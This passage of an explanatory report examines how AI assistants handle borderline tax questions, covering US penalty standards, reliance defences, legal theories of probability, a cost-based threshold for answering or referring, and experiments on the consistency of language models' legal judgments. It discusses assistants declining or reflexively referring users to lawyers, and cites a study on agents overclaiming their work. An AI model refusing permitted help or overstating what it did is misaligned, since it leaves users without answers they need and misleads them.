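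Practitioners supply the other numbers. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* calls them approximate percentages that people commonly attach to the terms, and notes that not all the terms are clearly defined. The table compares two lists by the tax lawyer Robert Wood, from *Seven Reasons To Get A Tax Opinion Before You File With IRS* (2022) and *How Tax Opinions Help Solidify Tax Positions And Prevent Penalties* (2024). The last column applies to ordinary items; the rules for tax shelters are stricter.

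| Confidence level | Percentage in the regulations | Wood, 2022 | Wood, 2024 | Protects against the understatement penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | None | 10–20% | 10–20% | No |
| Reasonable basis | None | 20% or 25% | About one in three | Only with disclosure |
| Substantial authority | None | About 40% | About 40% | Yes |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Yes |
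| Should | None | About 60% | About 60% | Yes |
| Will | None | Nearly assured | Nearly assured | Yes |

Within two years, the same lawyer raised the chance of success he associated with "reasonable basis" from 20% or 25% to about one in three. A position with a 30% chance would meet his earlier figure but fall just short of the later one. An assistant that converts its own probability into one of these labels would be relying on a convention that practitioners don't apply consistently.

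The labels also sound stronger than they are. On Wood's figures, a position with substantial authority loses more often than it wins. A user who reads "there is substantial authority for this deduction" could easily conclude that the deduction is probably good, when the phrase means that claiming it should not lead to the penalty. In a borderline case, the user needs to know both the chance of winning and whether the position is safe to file. According to the eCFR text, more than one position on the same item may have substantial authority, so two taxpayers with identical facts could file opposite answers and neither would face this penalty.

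Several details of the regulation bear on what an assistant should provide.

- The chance that the IRS will never audit the return does not count. Wood notes that audits are in fact rare, but an assistant that mixed this into its odds would be reporting the chance of getting away with a position instead of its legal strength.
- The taxpayer's own belief does not count either. What matters is the authorities themselves, on the day of filing or the last day of the tax year.
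- Conclusions in textbooks, articles and professional opinions are not authority. By the same logic an assistant's conclusion is not, though the statutes, cases and rulings it cites may be.
- An authority that reasons from the facts carries more weight than one that only announces a result. A private ruling issued to somebody else carries less weight than a published one, and very little once it is more than ten years old.

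A taxpayer who gets a private ruling on her own facts has substantial authority for following it, provided she told the IRS everything material and nothing has since overridden the ruling. If her position has only a reasonable basis, she can avoid a penalty by attaching a disclosure form to the return, normally Form 8275, but only if she has proper records. Disclosure also draws the IRS's attention to the weak position, which may be why some people prefer not to use it.

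According to The Tax Adviser, a human preparer whose return contains an unreasonable position can face a penalty of $1,000 or half the income from the job, whichever is greater. IRS practice rules also require preparers to warn clients about penalties that are reasonably likely to apply, and to tell them about avoiding those penalties through disclosure. An AI assistant that gives only a classification leaves out this warning.

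### Reasonable cause and reliance on an adviser

A taxpayer without substantial authority or disclosure can still argue that she had "reasonable cause" for the error and acted in good faith. Wood (2026) writes in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research* that this defence depends on what the taxpayer did, not on the legal authorities she can cite. The IRS gives most weight to her effort to report the right amount. An isolated arithmetic error may be excusable, as may unknowingly copying a slightly wrong figure from a payer's form.

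Relying on a professional is the classic example, but it does not work automatically. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.6664–4* (2014), such reliance is a defence only if it was reasonable in all the circumstances and in good faith. The Tax Court applies a three-part test from a 2000 case called *Neonatology*, which Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* sets out:

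1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

A mother and son who ran a used-car business failed this test in 2025. They blamed two bookkeepers and a return preparer, but offered no evidence that any of the three was qualified and could not prove what documents they had given them. They also had not reviewed their own returns.

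*Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (Federal Tax Procedure, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Tax Court accepted the reasonable-cause defence for taxpayers who had followed a consulting firm's advice on the research credit, a technical and fact-heavy tax break. The defence does not always require a hired expert. The law firm Freeman Law describes a 2026 case, *Janangelo*, in which the court excused a wife who had relied on her husband to prepare their joint returns, but held him liable for fraud.

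### Blaming the software

Taxpayers who blame tax software have done badly in court. In *Bunney v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court reasoned that the software is only as good as the information the user enters, and the court still quotes that line.

*The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, describes *Beacom v. Commissioner*, decided in August 2026. Gerald and Jean Beacom had used a tax credit that the tax software TurboTax carried forward from one return to the next. They thought the credit dated from between 1999 and 2005, but a flood had destroyed their records and they could not show where it came from. The court disallowed $11,057 of the credit, held that the software was not a professional tax adviser, and upheld a penalty of $2,211.40.

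*Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest v. Commissioner* is slightly more encouraging, because the Tax Court did not accept the IRS's argument that a software failure can never be reasonable cause. The law firm Gray Reed explains that an Arizona company had bought software to help it report cash payments of more than $10,000, as US law requires. The company missed some of the reports, and the IRS charged it $118,140 in penalties. The company still lost, because it could not show what had gone wrong or how it had installed the software and trained its staff. It also could not explain why a drop from 212 reports in 2014 to 116 in 2016 had seemed reasonable. The penalty for missing reports has its own version of the reasonable cause defence, so the ruling may not carry over fully to the 20% penalty.

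British tribunals have considered software too, though in cases about late returns, where the test is whether the taxpayer had a "reasonable excuse". In *Five Star (Development) Homes Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal did not accept third-party software as an excuse. In *Gerrit Wals v The Commissioners For HMRC* (2025), before the same tribunal, a taxpayer who pointed to his chartered accountant won his appeal for one penalty only.

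The outcomes in *Beacom* and *Dealers Auto Auction* both depended on missing proof. Neither involved the typical risk with an AI assistant in a borderline case, which is that a user enters complete and correct facts but receives a wrong legal classification. The maxim from *Bunney* fits that situation poorly because the fault would lie in the assistant's answer, not in the information the user entered.

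### Would relying on an AI assistant count?

As of early December 2026, neither country appears to have a published tax decision on whether following an AI assistant's answer excuses a penalty for an inaccurate return. The tax cases that mention AI, such as *Harber* (covered by the Law Gazette) and *Clinco* (covered in the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*), concern invented citations. Gray Reed notes that it is also an open question whether a client can still rely on an accountant who used AI.

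The Taxpayer Advocate Service, a unit of the IRS that helps taxpayers, has given only general advice. Its page *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, updated in January 2026, warns people not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice and reminds them that they are still responsible for their returns. Wood says the Service takes a stronger view, that relying on AI advice no professional has checked is unlikely to count as reasonable. That view does not appear on the page, which does not discuss penalties. Wood may well be right about how the IRS would respond, but an assistant should not present his reading as official policy.

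Under the *Neonatology* test, the obvious obstacle for someone who relied on an AI assistant is the requirement of a competent professional, since the Tax Court has already held that tax software is not one. She could be in a stronger position than the used-car dealers on the information she supplied, because a saved conversation records exactly what she disclosed, though it would also show anything she left out. Good faith is harder to predict. The Taxpayer Advocate Service notes that two leading tax companies tell users to verify what their chatbots say, and the IRS could argue that someone who ignored such a warning did not rely reasonably.

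An assistant's answer can help a US taxpayer avoid the penalty even if a court never accepts the assistant as an adviser. Substantial authority is an objective test, so it does not matter whether a lawyer, a library or a chatbot found the cases. An assistant that identifies the real authorities on both sides, and flags when disclosure or a ruling would be wise, protects its user better than one that only gives a confident conclusion.

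### Mistakes that never reach a court

Published decisions are a poor guide to how often wrong answers harm people. *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* (Farris, 2026), an opinion article for accountants, describes practitioners who correct clients' AI-generated errors before an audit can begin. Those clients may pay for extra professional time, but no published decision records the error. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that incorrect answers from the IRS's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. If nobody audits such a return, the mistake may go unnoticed.

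The gap is probably widest for people who pay too much. The IRS has no reason to take the designer to court for leaving out a $30,000 deduction, and she may never learn she could have claimed it. When a shop adds VAT to a zero-rated snack, HMRC treats the overcharge as a commercial matter between the shop and its customer. Few people would pursue 20p, and most would not know they had paid it. These shoppers bear part of the cost of the assistant's answer, though they never used it. To estimate this harm, researchers would have to recheck returns and prices that nobody had disputed.

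## Theory: when to answer, give odds, set out both readings or refer

A shop that is unsure whether to charge VAT on a snack needs to know how likely each mistake is to weigh the cost of wrongly leaving out the tax against the cost of wrongly adding it. An assistant might say the snack is "70% likely to be zero-rated". Legal theorists would disagree about what that means, because they disagree about whether the snack has a correct classification before anyone rules on it.

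### What "70% likely to be zero-rated" means

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wants to know only the law to look at it as a bad man would, who cares nothing for legal principle and wants to know what the courts are likely to do to him. For Holmes the law was "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, the 70% means there is a seven in ten chance that a tribunal would choose zero-rating if it ruled on the snack. Anyone can test an assistant's forecasts of this kind by comparing a large number of them with later decisions.

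The assistant has to say which decision it is forecasting, though. The marshmallow seller won before two tribunals, lost in the Court of Appeal and then won again, so a forecast of the next decision could differ sharply from a forecast of the final one. The assistant also has to leave out the chance that HMRC never checks the classification, as the US penalty rules do, although Holmes's bad man would count it.

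One objection to Holmes's definition is that it is useless to the tribunal, which cannot decide a case by predicting its own decision. The objection matters less here because Holmes was describing the work of lawyers who advise clients, and an assistant is in the same position.

Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is split over whether that makes it sacrilegious. Dworkin thought the question could still have a right answer, just as there is a fact about whether Richard III murdered the princes, however unsure historians are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretivist Theories of Law* (2003), interpretivist theories like Dworkin's hold that legal rights follow from the principles that best justify a community's political practices.

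For Dworkin, then, the 70% can express confidence in a claim that is already true or false. It need not equal the chance of a favourable ruling, because tribunals make mistakes. If they reached the right answer nine times in ten, a snack with a 70% chance of being zero-rated would have a 66% chance of being ruled zero-rated (63 points from correct rulings and 3 from mistaken ones). But nobody can measure that error rate, since the only results on record are the tribunals' own. A further challenge to Dworkin, considered in an essay in an American Philosophical Association newsletter, is disagreement about values. Two judges who start from different principles may find different "best" justifications, and more evidence about the snack would not settle their disagreement.

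Hart would say that a true borderline case has no right answer to be confident about until the tribunal chooses one. On this view, the 70% could combine doubt about whether the snack is borderline with a forecast of how a tribunal would use its discretion. Suppose an assistant assigns a 40% chance that the settled meaning of the words makes the snack zero-rated, a 20% chance that it makes the snack standard-rated, and a 40% chance that the question is open. If tribunals decide open questions like this for the seller three times in four, the chance that the seller would win is 40% plus 30%, or 70%, but the chance that the snack is *already* zero-rated is only 40%.

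The theories therefore disagree about what the law is today, but all three allow a forecast, which is what a shop can act on. The statement "If HMRC challenged this, I think there is about a 70% chance that the First-tier Tribunal would find it zero-rated" makes sense under all three.

The word "borderline" needs similar care because it can suggest a middle category. Dworkin points out that asking whether Tom is young or old overlooks the possibility that he is middle-aged, and he imagines a legal system with "inchoate" contracts, which judges may enforce or not as they think best. VAT has no such category for a snack that is half cake and half biscuit, so a user who is told that her product is borderline still has to decide whether to charge the tax.

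### Predicting the ruling

The simplest policy is to predict how a court would decide and give that as the answer. Its best-known advocate in tax is Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto. In *Turning Standards into Rules Part 1* (2018), he argues that tax lawyers already make such predictions, because advising a client requires working out how a court would characterise the client's situation. Their predictions may rest on crude rules of thumb, on the cases they happen to have handled, or on what the client would like to hear. A machine-learning model that analyses the facts and outcomes of many past cases might find patterns they miss. Alarie told Tax Notes (2020) that the method amounts to reverse engineering how courts get from facts to outcomes.

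There is also a fairness argument. Blue J's *The Impact of Machine Learning on Tax Law* starts from the idea that the same rules should apply consistently to every taxpayer. If so, outcomes should be predictable, and a taxpayer without an expensive adviser should be able to find out the likely outcome.

Alarie is also chief executive of Blue J, which makes tax-prediction software, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. To its credit, the company has published predictions and revisited them. Alarie and Griffin (2022) review a year of its forecasts about US federal income tax cases. Some of those cases were pending at the time, but others had recently ended, and forecasting a known result is a much weaker test.

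One objection is that past cases mislead when the legal test changes. A model trained on VAT decisions up to 2024 would have learned the approach to marshmallows that the Court of Appeal rejected in March 2025. Alarie could reply that human advisers were caught out too and that developers can retrain a model, but retraining helps only after the change. Before the ruling, the seller needed to know that the tribunal had not answered HMRC's main argument, which a bare prediction leaves out.

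Alarie wrote in 2018 about models trained on the facts and outcomes of tax cases. A general-purpose assistant may never have had that training, so a good record of predictions for one would be poor evidence about the other.

### Adding the odds

An assistant that predicts only the outcome gives the same answer whether the chance is 95% or 55%. Stating the odds shows the difference, and US tax advisers already do something similar when they grade a position as "more likely than not" or "should". Blue J's *How Do Financial Risk Factors Affect Debt vs Equity Determinations* (2018) claimed that algorithms had consistently made better probabilistic predictions than people. The claim is about prediction in general, with bail decisions as one example, and does not establish that today's assistants give accurate odds on VAT.

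*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops with 20 legal experts, several of whom said that an AI system should not estimate a user's chance of winning. They regarded such an estimate as legal opinion, which calls for judgment about the user's situation, rather than legal information. Other participants worried that users leave out important facts. These are good reasons for an assistant to ask for the facts first and to say what its estimate assumes. They are weaker reasons for withholding an estimate, because the shop has to pick a rate anyway and would otherwise guess.

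False precision is a more serious worry. Few people could justify odds of 70% rather than 65% on how a new snack will be classified. An assistant can give a range instead, which is often enough because the same choice may make sense anywhere from 75% to 90%.

The baker also needs to know why the answer is uncertain, which odds alone do not show. An assistant might say "60%" because she has not said whether her sausage rolls sit in a heated cabinet, which it could settle by asking her. Or it might say "60%" because two tribunals have disagreed about biscuits like hers, and nothing she could tell it would settle that.

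### Setting out both readings

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue for showing users the competing interpretations. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model producing only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally argue about meaning. They count vagueness as a form of ambiguity, so "cake" and "biscuit" qualify.

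Their legal example is a US insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model, which answered yes to some prompts and no to others, with a tidy explanation. Judges ordinarily compare the possible definitions and publicly defend their choice, which the losing side can challenge on appeal.

When this happens, the user may not hear about the other reasonable reading, or learn that her product fits neither category well. Gur-Arieh and her colleagues criticise the US tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant for the second problem, because taxpayers must answer yes or no to questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". They suggest that such a user might need "a brief map of the gray zone", explaining why the case could go either way. For the marshmallow seller in late 2025, that map would have been short: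 people eat some of the marshmallows from a skewer and some by hand, and nobody has decided how to count the s'mores.

They also worry that a few widely used models could give thousands of shops the same reading, without safeguards like those in the courts. Courts can keep a question open, for example by deciding a case on narrow grounds, and their rulings can be appealed. If every maker of a new snack were told it was standard-rated and charged the tax, perhaps no one would ever bring the case that would test that reading. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens, in tax or anywhere else. They also accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful.

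An assistant can explain both readings and still recommend one, which answers the practical objection that a shop cannot charge two rates on the same item. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose a control that switches between a best guess and the alternatives. Their argument also holds if Dworkin is right that only one reading is correct, because the user does not know which one it is.

A stronger objection is that setting out both readings can make a settled question look open. Someone selling Jaffa Cakes needs to know that they are zero-rated, not read the arguments over whether they are cakes or biscuits. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) sensibly proposes that an ideal legal AI should give the correct answer as far as the law determines one, and otherwise identify the points of real dispute.

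They use the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent to explain how a question moves from one group to the other. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle under the park rule because its dangerous speed outweighs its recreational use. A later court must then treat an equally fast motor scooter as a vehicle. It must let in a child's tricycle, which raises no concern about speed. An ambulance's use in emergencies is a reason that no court has weighed, so the later court may decide either way.

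An assistant could use the same test to decide whether to give an answer or set out both readings. It would give an answer if an authority that binds the decision-maker had already ranked the reasons in the user's case. In UK food cases there is often no such authority, because so many of the decisions come from the First-tier Tribunal, which doesn't set binding precedent. The maker of a third biscuit like Nutella's or Blissfuls would therefore get both readings.

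An easier test is to ask the model several times. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an online content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy and sends the case to a human if the verdicts differ. This would catch some borderline products. It would also flag clear ones when the model's answer changed with the wording, and it would miss a disputed question if the model gave the same answer every time.

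### Declining and referring

An assistant could instead refuse to classify the product and tell the user whom to ask. In workshops that Cheong and colleagues ran in August 2023, most of the 20 experts preferred a slightly different approach, in which the assistant provides relevant law and helps the user work out the "right questions to ask". The experts, most of them in the United States, considered realistic questions on matters such as housing, employment and family law. The preferred responses were in the middle of a range of seven types, from a content warning or a refusal to a recommended course of action. Nobody chose the bare warning and few chose the recommendation.

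The participants thought an assistant should not apply the law to the user's own situation. It could tell someone that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but not that falling asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car might count. For the shop, the assistant would explain the VAT rule on biscuits without applying it to the snack. Two participants singled out tax as a field in which even experienced attorneys have to make "judgment calls".

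These 20 people were reacting to the models of 2023, and those who used AI more were more open to detailed, tailored answers. But their concerns went beyond accuracy. A lawyer has to keep a client's information confidential and can be liable for negligent advice, whereas AI companies' terms commonly leave the user to bear the loss.

More recent evidence supports the worry about missing facts. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, asked four attorneys to review chatbot conversations in their own fields. When users asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested strategies such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney who reviewed these answers said a competent lawyer would first find out about the homeowner's finances and whether delay would help.

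The same study shows that AI models have moved away from declining legal questions, and that many responses both give advice and refer the user elsewhere. The researchers based their questions on 65 US court cases about people who practised law without a licence, and put them to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. By their count, 58.4% of the 26,910 responses gave legal advice, and 81.0% suggested an attorney or legal aid organisation (61.5% if only firm recommendations count). These figures total more than 100%, so at least 39% of the responses did both.

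Newer models gave advice more often. The study also reports that they refer users less, but that trend is weaker and could be chance (p = 0.077). The decline within a conversation is clearer, with the referral rate dropping by 12.6 percentage points between the first and second replies for the median model. So a user who keeps asking about her snack may see the suggestion to consult someone only at the start. None of the five legal fields tested was tax. A language model did the labelling, and it agreed with the human labellers less than they agreed with each other.

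The main argument against referral is that many people cannot afford a lawyer, so "ask a professional" leaves them with nothing. Escher and colleagues answer that nobody has shown chatbot advice to be better than nothing, and they cite evidence that litigants who draft court documents with AI have worse outcomes. That evidence is not decisive, because people who turn to AI may already have had weaker cases. In tax, the user can sometimes ask the agency for a ruling instead, though whether that is worth the trouble depends on how much money is at stake.

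### A threshold based on cost

Let *p* be the chance that zero-rating is correct. Let *L1* be the shop's loss if it wrongly zero-rates the snack, and *L2* its loss if it wrongly charges VAT. If the shop zero-rates, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L1*. If it charges VAT, its expected loss is *p* × *L2*. Zero-rating is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *L1* < *p* × *L2*

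which rearranges to

*p* > *L1* / (*L1* + *L2*).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50% and the shop should choose the more likely answer, but the losses usually differ. Suppose the shop expects to take £100,000 from the snack at its present price. If it zero-rates and is wrong, it owes one-sixth of that, £16,667, which it could have added to the price had it known. If it charges VAT and is wrong, assume it loses £10,000 in profit to cheaper rivals. The threshold is then 16,667 / 26,667, or 62.5%.

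Suppose the assistant puts the chance that zero-rating is correct at 60%. Zero-rating has an expected loss of 40% of £16,667, or £6,667. Charging VAT has an expected loss of 60% of £10,000, or £6,000. The shop should charge VAT, even though zero-rating is more likely to be correct. An assistant that reported only the more likely classification would have steered the shop towards the option with the higher expected loss.

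On the same figures, if a ruling settled the point before the shop set its price, the shop would avoid both mistakes, so at 60% it would save an expected £6,000. It should spend no more than that on getting a ruling, counting fees, time and delay.

| Chance that zero-rating is correct | Expected loss if the shop zero-rates | Expected loss if it charges VAT | Cheaper choice | Most a ruling is worth |
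|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | £833 | £9,500 | Zero-rate | £833 |
| 80% | £3,333 | £8,000 | Zero-rate | £3,333 |
| 62.5% | £6,250 | £6,250 | Either | £6,250 |
| 60% | £6,667 | £6,000 | Charge VAT | £6,000 |
| 10% | £15,000 | £1,000 | Charge VAT | £1,000 |

A ruling is worth most at the threshold, where the two choices are equally bad, and little when the answer is nearly certain. Its value depends as much on the sums involved as on the odds. A market trader who sells £1,000 worth of the same snack has losses one-hundredth the size of the shop's, so at 60% a ruling is worth £60 to her. It makes sense to refer the shop to an adviser, but the trader would do better with a best guess and the reasons for it, because referring her is close to giving her no answer.

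The £6,000 is also an upper limit, because a ruling is worth less if it arrives after the shop has set its prices or if a tribunal might overturn it, as with HMRC's ruling on Nutella biscuits.

Two of the experts in the workshops said that an assistant should not provide cost-benefit analysis at all. They have a point if they mean that it should not decide for users how much risk to accept. But the shop's owner weighs these losses, however badly, whenever he or she sets a price, and showing the calculation at least lets the owner correct the figures.

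### Costs the assistant does not know, and costs of its owner

Those figures are the weakest part of the method. A shop can estimate its takings but will rarely know how many customers a higher price would drive away. If *L2* were £5,000 instead of £10,000, the threshold would rise to 77%, and if it were £20,000, the threshold would fall to 45%. At *p* = 60%, the advice would therefore change somewhere between *L2* = £5,000 and *L2* = £20,000. A careless-error penalty of 30% would add £5,000 to *L1* and raise the original threshold to 68%.

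An assistant can partly avoid this problem by asking the owner whether *L2* is above or below a threshold. With a 60% chance and £16,667 of tax at risk, the two choices cost the same when *L2* is about £11,100. The assistant could therefore tell her that charging VAT is cheaper unless she thinks charging it needlessly would cost her more than that. She may find this easier to judge than an exact figure.

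Comparing expected losses also gives no extra weight to a small chance of ruin. If an unexpected bill for £16,667 would close the shop, its owner might reasonably charge VAT even at 80%.

The formula also doesn't account for what a taxpayer may properly claim. The American designer with the doubtful $30,000 expense loses $7,200 if she wrongly leaves out the deduction and risks a $1,440 penalty if she wrongly takes it. Ignoring interest, her threshold for claiming it is 1,440 / 8,640, or about 17%. If she applied the formula mechanically, she would claim the deduction even if it had about a five-in-six chance of failing. An assistant should use the formula only to choose between positions that have enough legal support to put on a return.

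The company that runs the assistant has different incentives from the user. It gains if people find the answers helpful, while a disclaimer may leave them to pay for the mistakes, which encourages it to answer too readily. The risk of lawsuits has the opposite effect. Escher and colleagues describe *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person. A company that feared losing such a case might refer everyone to a lawyer, even the market trader with £60 at stake.

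Company policy seems to affect the answers. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic instructed its Claude models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In its January 2026 guidelines, Anthropic dropped that instruction and compared Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released that June, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released the previous October. Fable 5 was Anthropic's top paid model and Haiku 4.5 its free one, so the policy change may not explain the whole gap.

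## Experiments on consistency and ordinary meaning

A shop that acts on an assistant's forecast needs to know whether the answer would change if someone repeated or reworded the question. Researchers have tested both, mostly on contracts and court appeals rather than tax, and have found three separate failures. A model may change its answer when someone repeats the identical question, or when only irrelevant wording changes. It may also answer the same way every time but differ from the people or courts whose view matters.

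### The same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. It used 500 hard questions about which of two parties should win a case. Each came from a decision of a US federal Court of Appeals, the level below the Supreme Court, in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the models under test had almost certainly seen the original decisions in training.

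The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times, in identical words, with the temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, and at 0 it should always choose the most probable one. If a model chose one party 14 times and the other 6 times, its stability on that question was 14/20, or 70%. The researchers counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers chose a different party from the rest.

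| Model | Questions on which the winner changed | Share | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The o1 model, which does not allow a temperature of 0, picked different winners across repeated runs on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A question counted as inconsistent if even one of 20 answers differed, and such near-unanimous results were common for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

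A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results and found no unsound analysis in any. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. A user who asked once would have received a competent argument for one side and no hint that the next run might favour the other, which is a form of ambiguity collapse.

A model can answer consistently even where the law is open. All these questions had divided the judges, but the three models mostly changed their choice of winner on different questions. All three did so on only 24 questions, about twice the number expected by chance, so most of the inconsistency came from the particular model rather than the question. The models also agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, far more often than any of them agreed with the courts, so a second model's agreement is weak confirmation of the first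 model's answer.

### Why temperature 0 still leaves room for chance

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of a sum can change its total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds back to 100 after each step. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs a vast number of such sums, with much finer rounding. The company running it may split the work between processors that finish in a different order each time, or send the next request to a different kind of machine.

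The resulting differences are tiny, and the model usually still picks the same word. When two words are nearly tied, though, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word, so the analysis may start to favour the other party. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest rounding and differences between machines as causes, but they could not check because the models are proprietary.

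### Newer models

All of those models are now old. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of the 500 questions on models from 2026, but several newer experiments address the same point.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, gave recent models a contract and a statement about it, such as whether someone may copy confidential information. The model had to decide whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. In one part of the study, the researchers asked about each of 30 contracts 12 times in identical form and 12 times while varying only the form, by hiding or showing other statements, requesting one answer or all of them, and changing the order.

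| Model | Same answer all 12 times: identical form | Same answer all 12 times: varied form | Right all 12 times: identical form | Right all 12 times: varied form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

The results show all three failures. GPT-5.6 Terra gave different answers to identical requests on six contracts. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on one, but its answers changed on seven when the form of the request varied. Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed its answer to identical requests, but it gave the same wrong answer 12 times on five contracts. In an earlier round with varied requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept to one answer on 28 of 30 contracts, and six of those answers were wrong. Thirty contracts is a small sample, and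 these questions are easier than a borderline tax case because a careful reader can settle them from the contract.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to decide which US state's law governed the damages for a car accident, in a case designed to have a clear legal answer. They ran the model 25 times on each of eight versions of the case, at a temperature of 1, and it gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time.

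Newer models can therefore be very consistent where the law dictates a result, but cases that divide judges are a harder test. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 model set-ups on 15 such cases, five of them from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. Other AI models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. If the writers' skill made no difference, each writer would have won half the time. When the large commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided the cases, the strongest writer beat the weakest in about 66% to 79% of trials. Some of this effect is desirable, because a judge ought to respond to a good argument. But a shopkeeper who describes her own snack to an assistant usually supplies only one side's argument.

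Tests outside law also show that a model can judge the same item differently when asked again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each at temperature 0, and its verdict varied on 10 of the pairs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them.

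### Ordinary meaning and the trampoline

Many legal disputes depend on a word's "ordinary meaning", which is how ordinary speakers would understand it. HMRC applies a version of this test to food when it asks how the person in the street would see a product. US judges often rely on dictionaries and their own intuition. Some also use surveys or corpora, which are large collections of real text that can be searched for patterns of use.

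In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit tried chatbots in an insurance dispute over an in-ground trampoline. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) reports that he asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT defined it as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, with examples such as planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features. This definition doesn't settle whether the trampoline counts as landscaping, since it could be a practical feature of a garden or just a piece of play equipment.

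Newsom described the experiment in a concurring opinion, which gives his own reasoning and not the court's ruling. He argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on everything from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He said they are also easy to consult, whereas judges rarely have the time or money for a survey. He thought a judge who publishes both the question and the reply is more transparent than one who picks a dictionary definition without explaining why.

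He also warned that models can invent things, that their training text may under-represent people who write little online, and that lawyers may hunt for a prompt that produces the answer they want. When he asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", ChatGPT described only the sled, although in some regions the word also means a knitted cap. His conclusion was "a pretty firm 'maybe'". In a second case, about whether threatening someone with a gun "physically restrained" them, he gave models a supporting role alongside dictionaries.

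### Changing only the wording

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested Newsom's assumption that training on a huge amount of text makes a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. The study used 138 invented insurance claims based on real policies. In one, a car policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages a satnav. More than 1,300 Americans had judged the same claims in an earlier study, with about 30 judgments per claim.

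The researchers asked 15 models about every claim in nine ways, without changing the facts. The simplest version asked whether the policyholder was covered, yes or no. Others reversed the order of "yes" and "no", offered lettered options, or asked whether the model agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its first word, rather than reading a written answer.

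The table gives results for the versions trained to follow instructions, using each model's best wording. R² measures how much of the variation in people's views a model's probabilities account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Model | "Covered" verdicts out of 138, simplest wording | Claims with one verdict across all nine wordings | Best match with people (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 5 | 0.60 |
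| Llama 70B | 59 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Ministral 8B | 75 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Llama 8B | 0 | 3 | 0.20 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53 | 0 | 0.18 |
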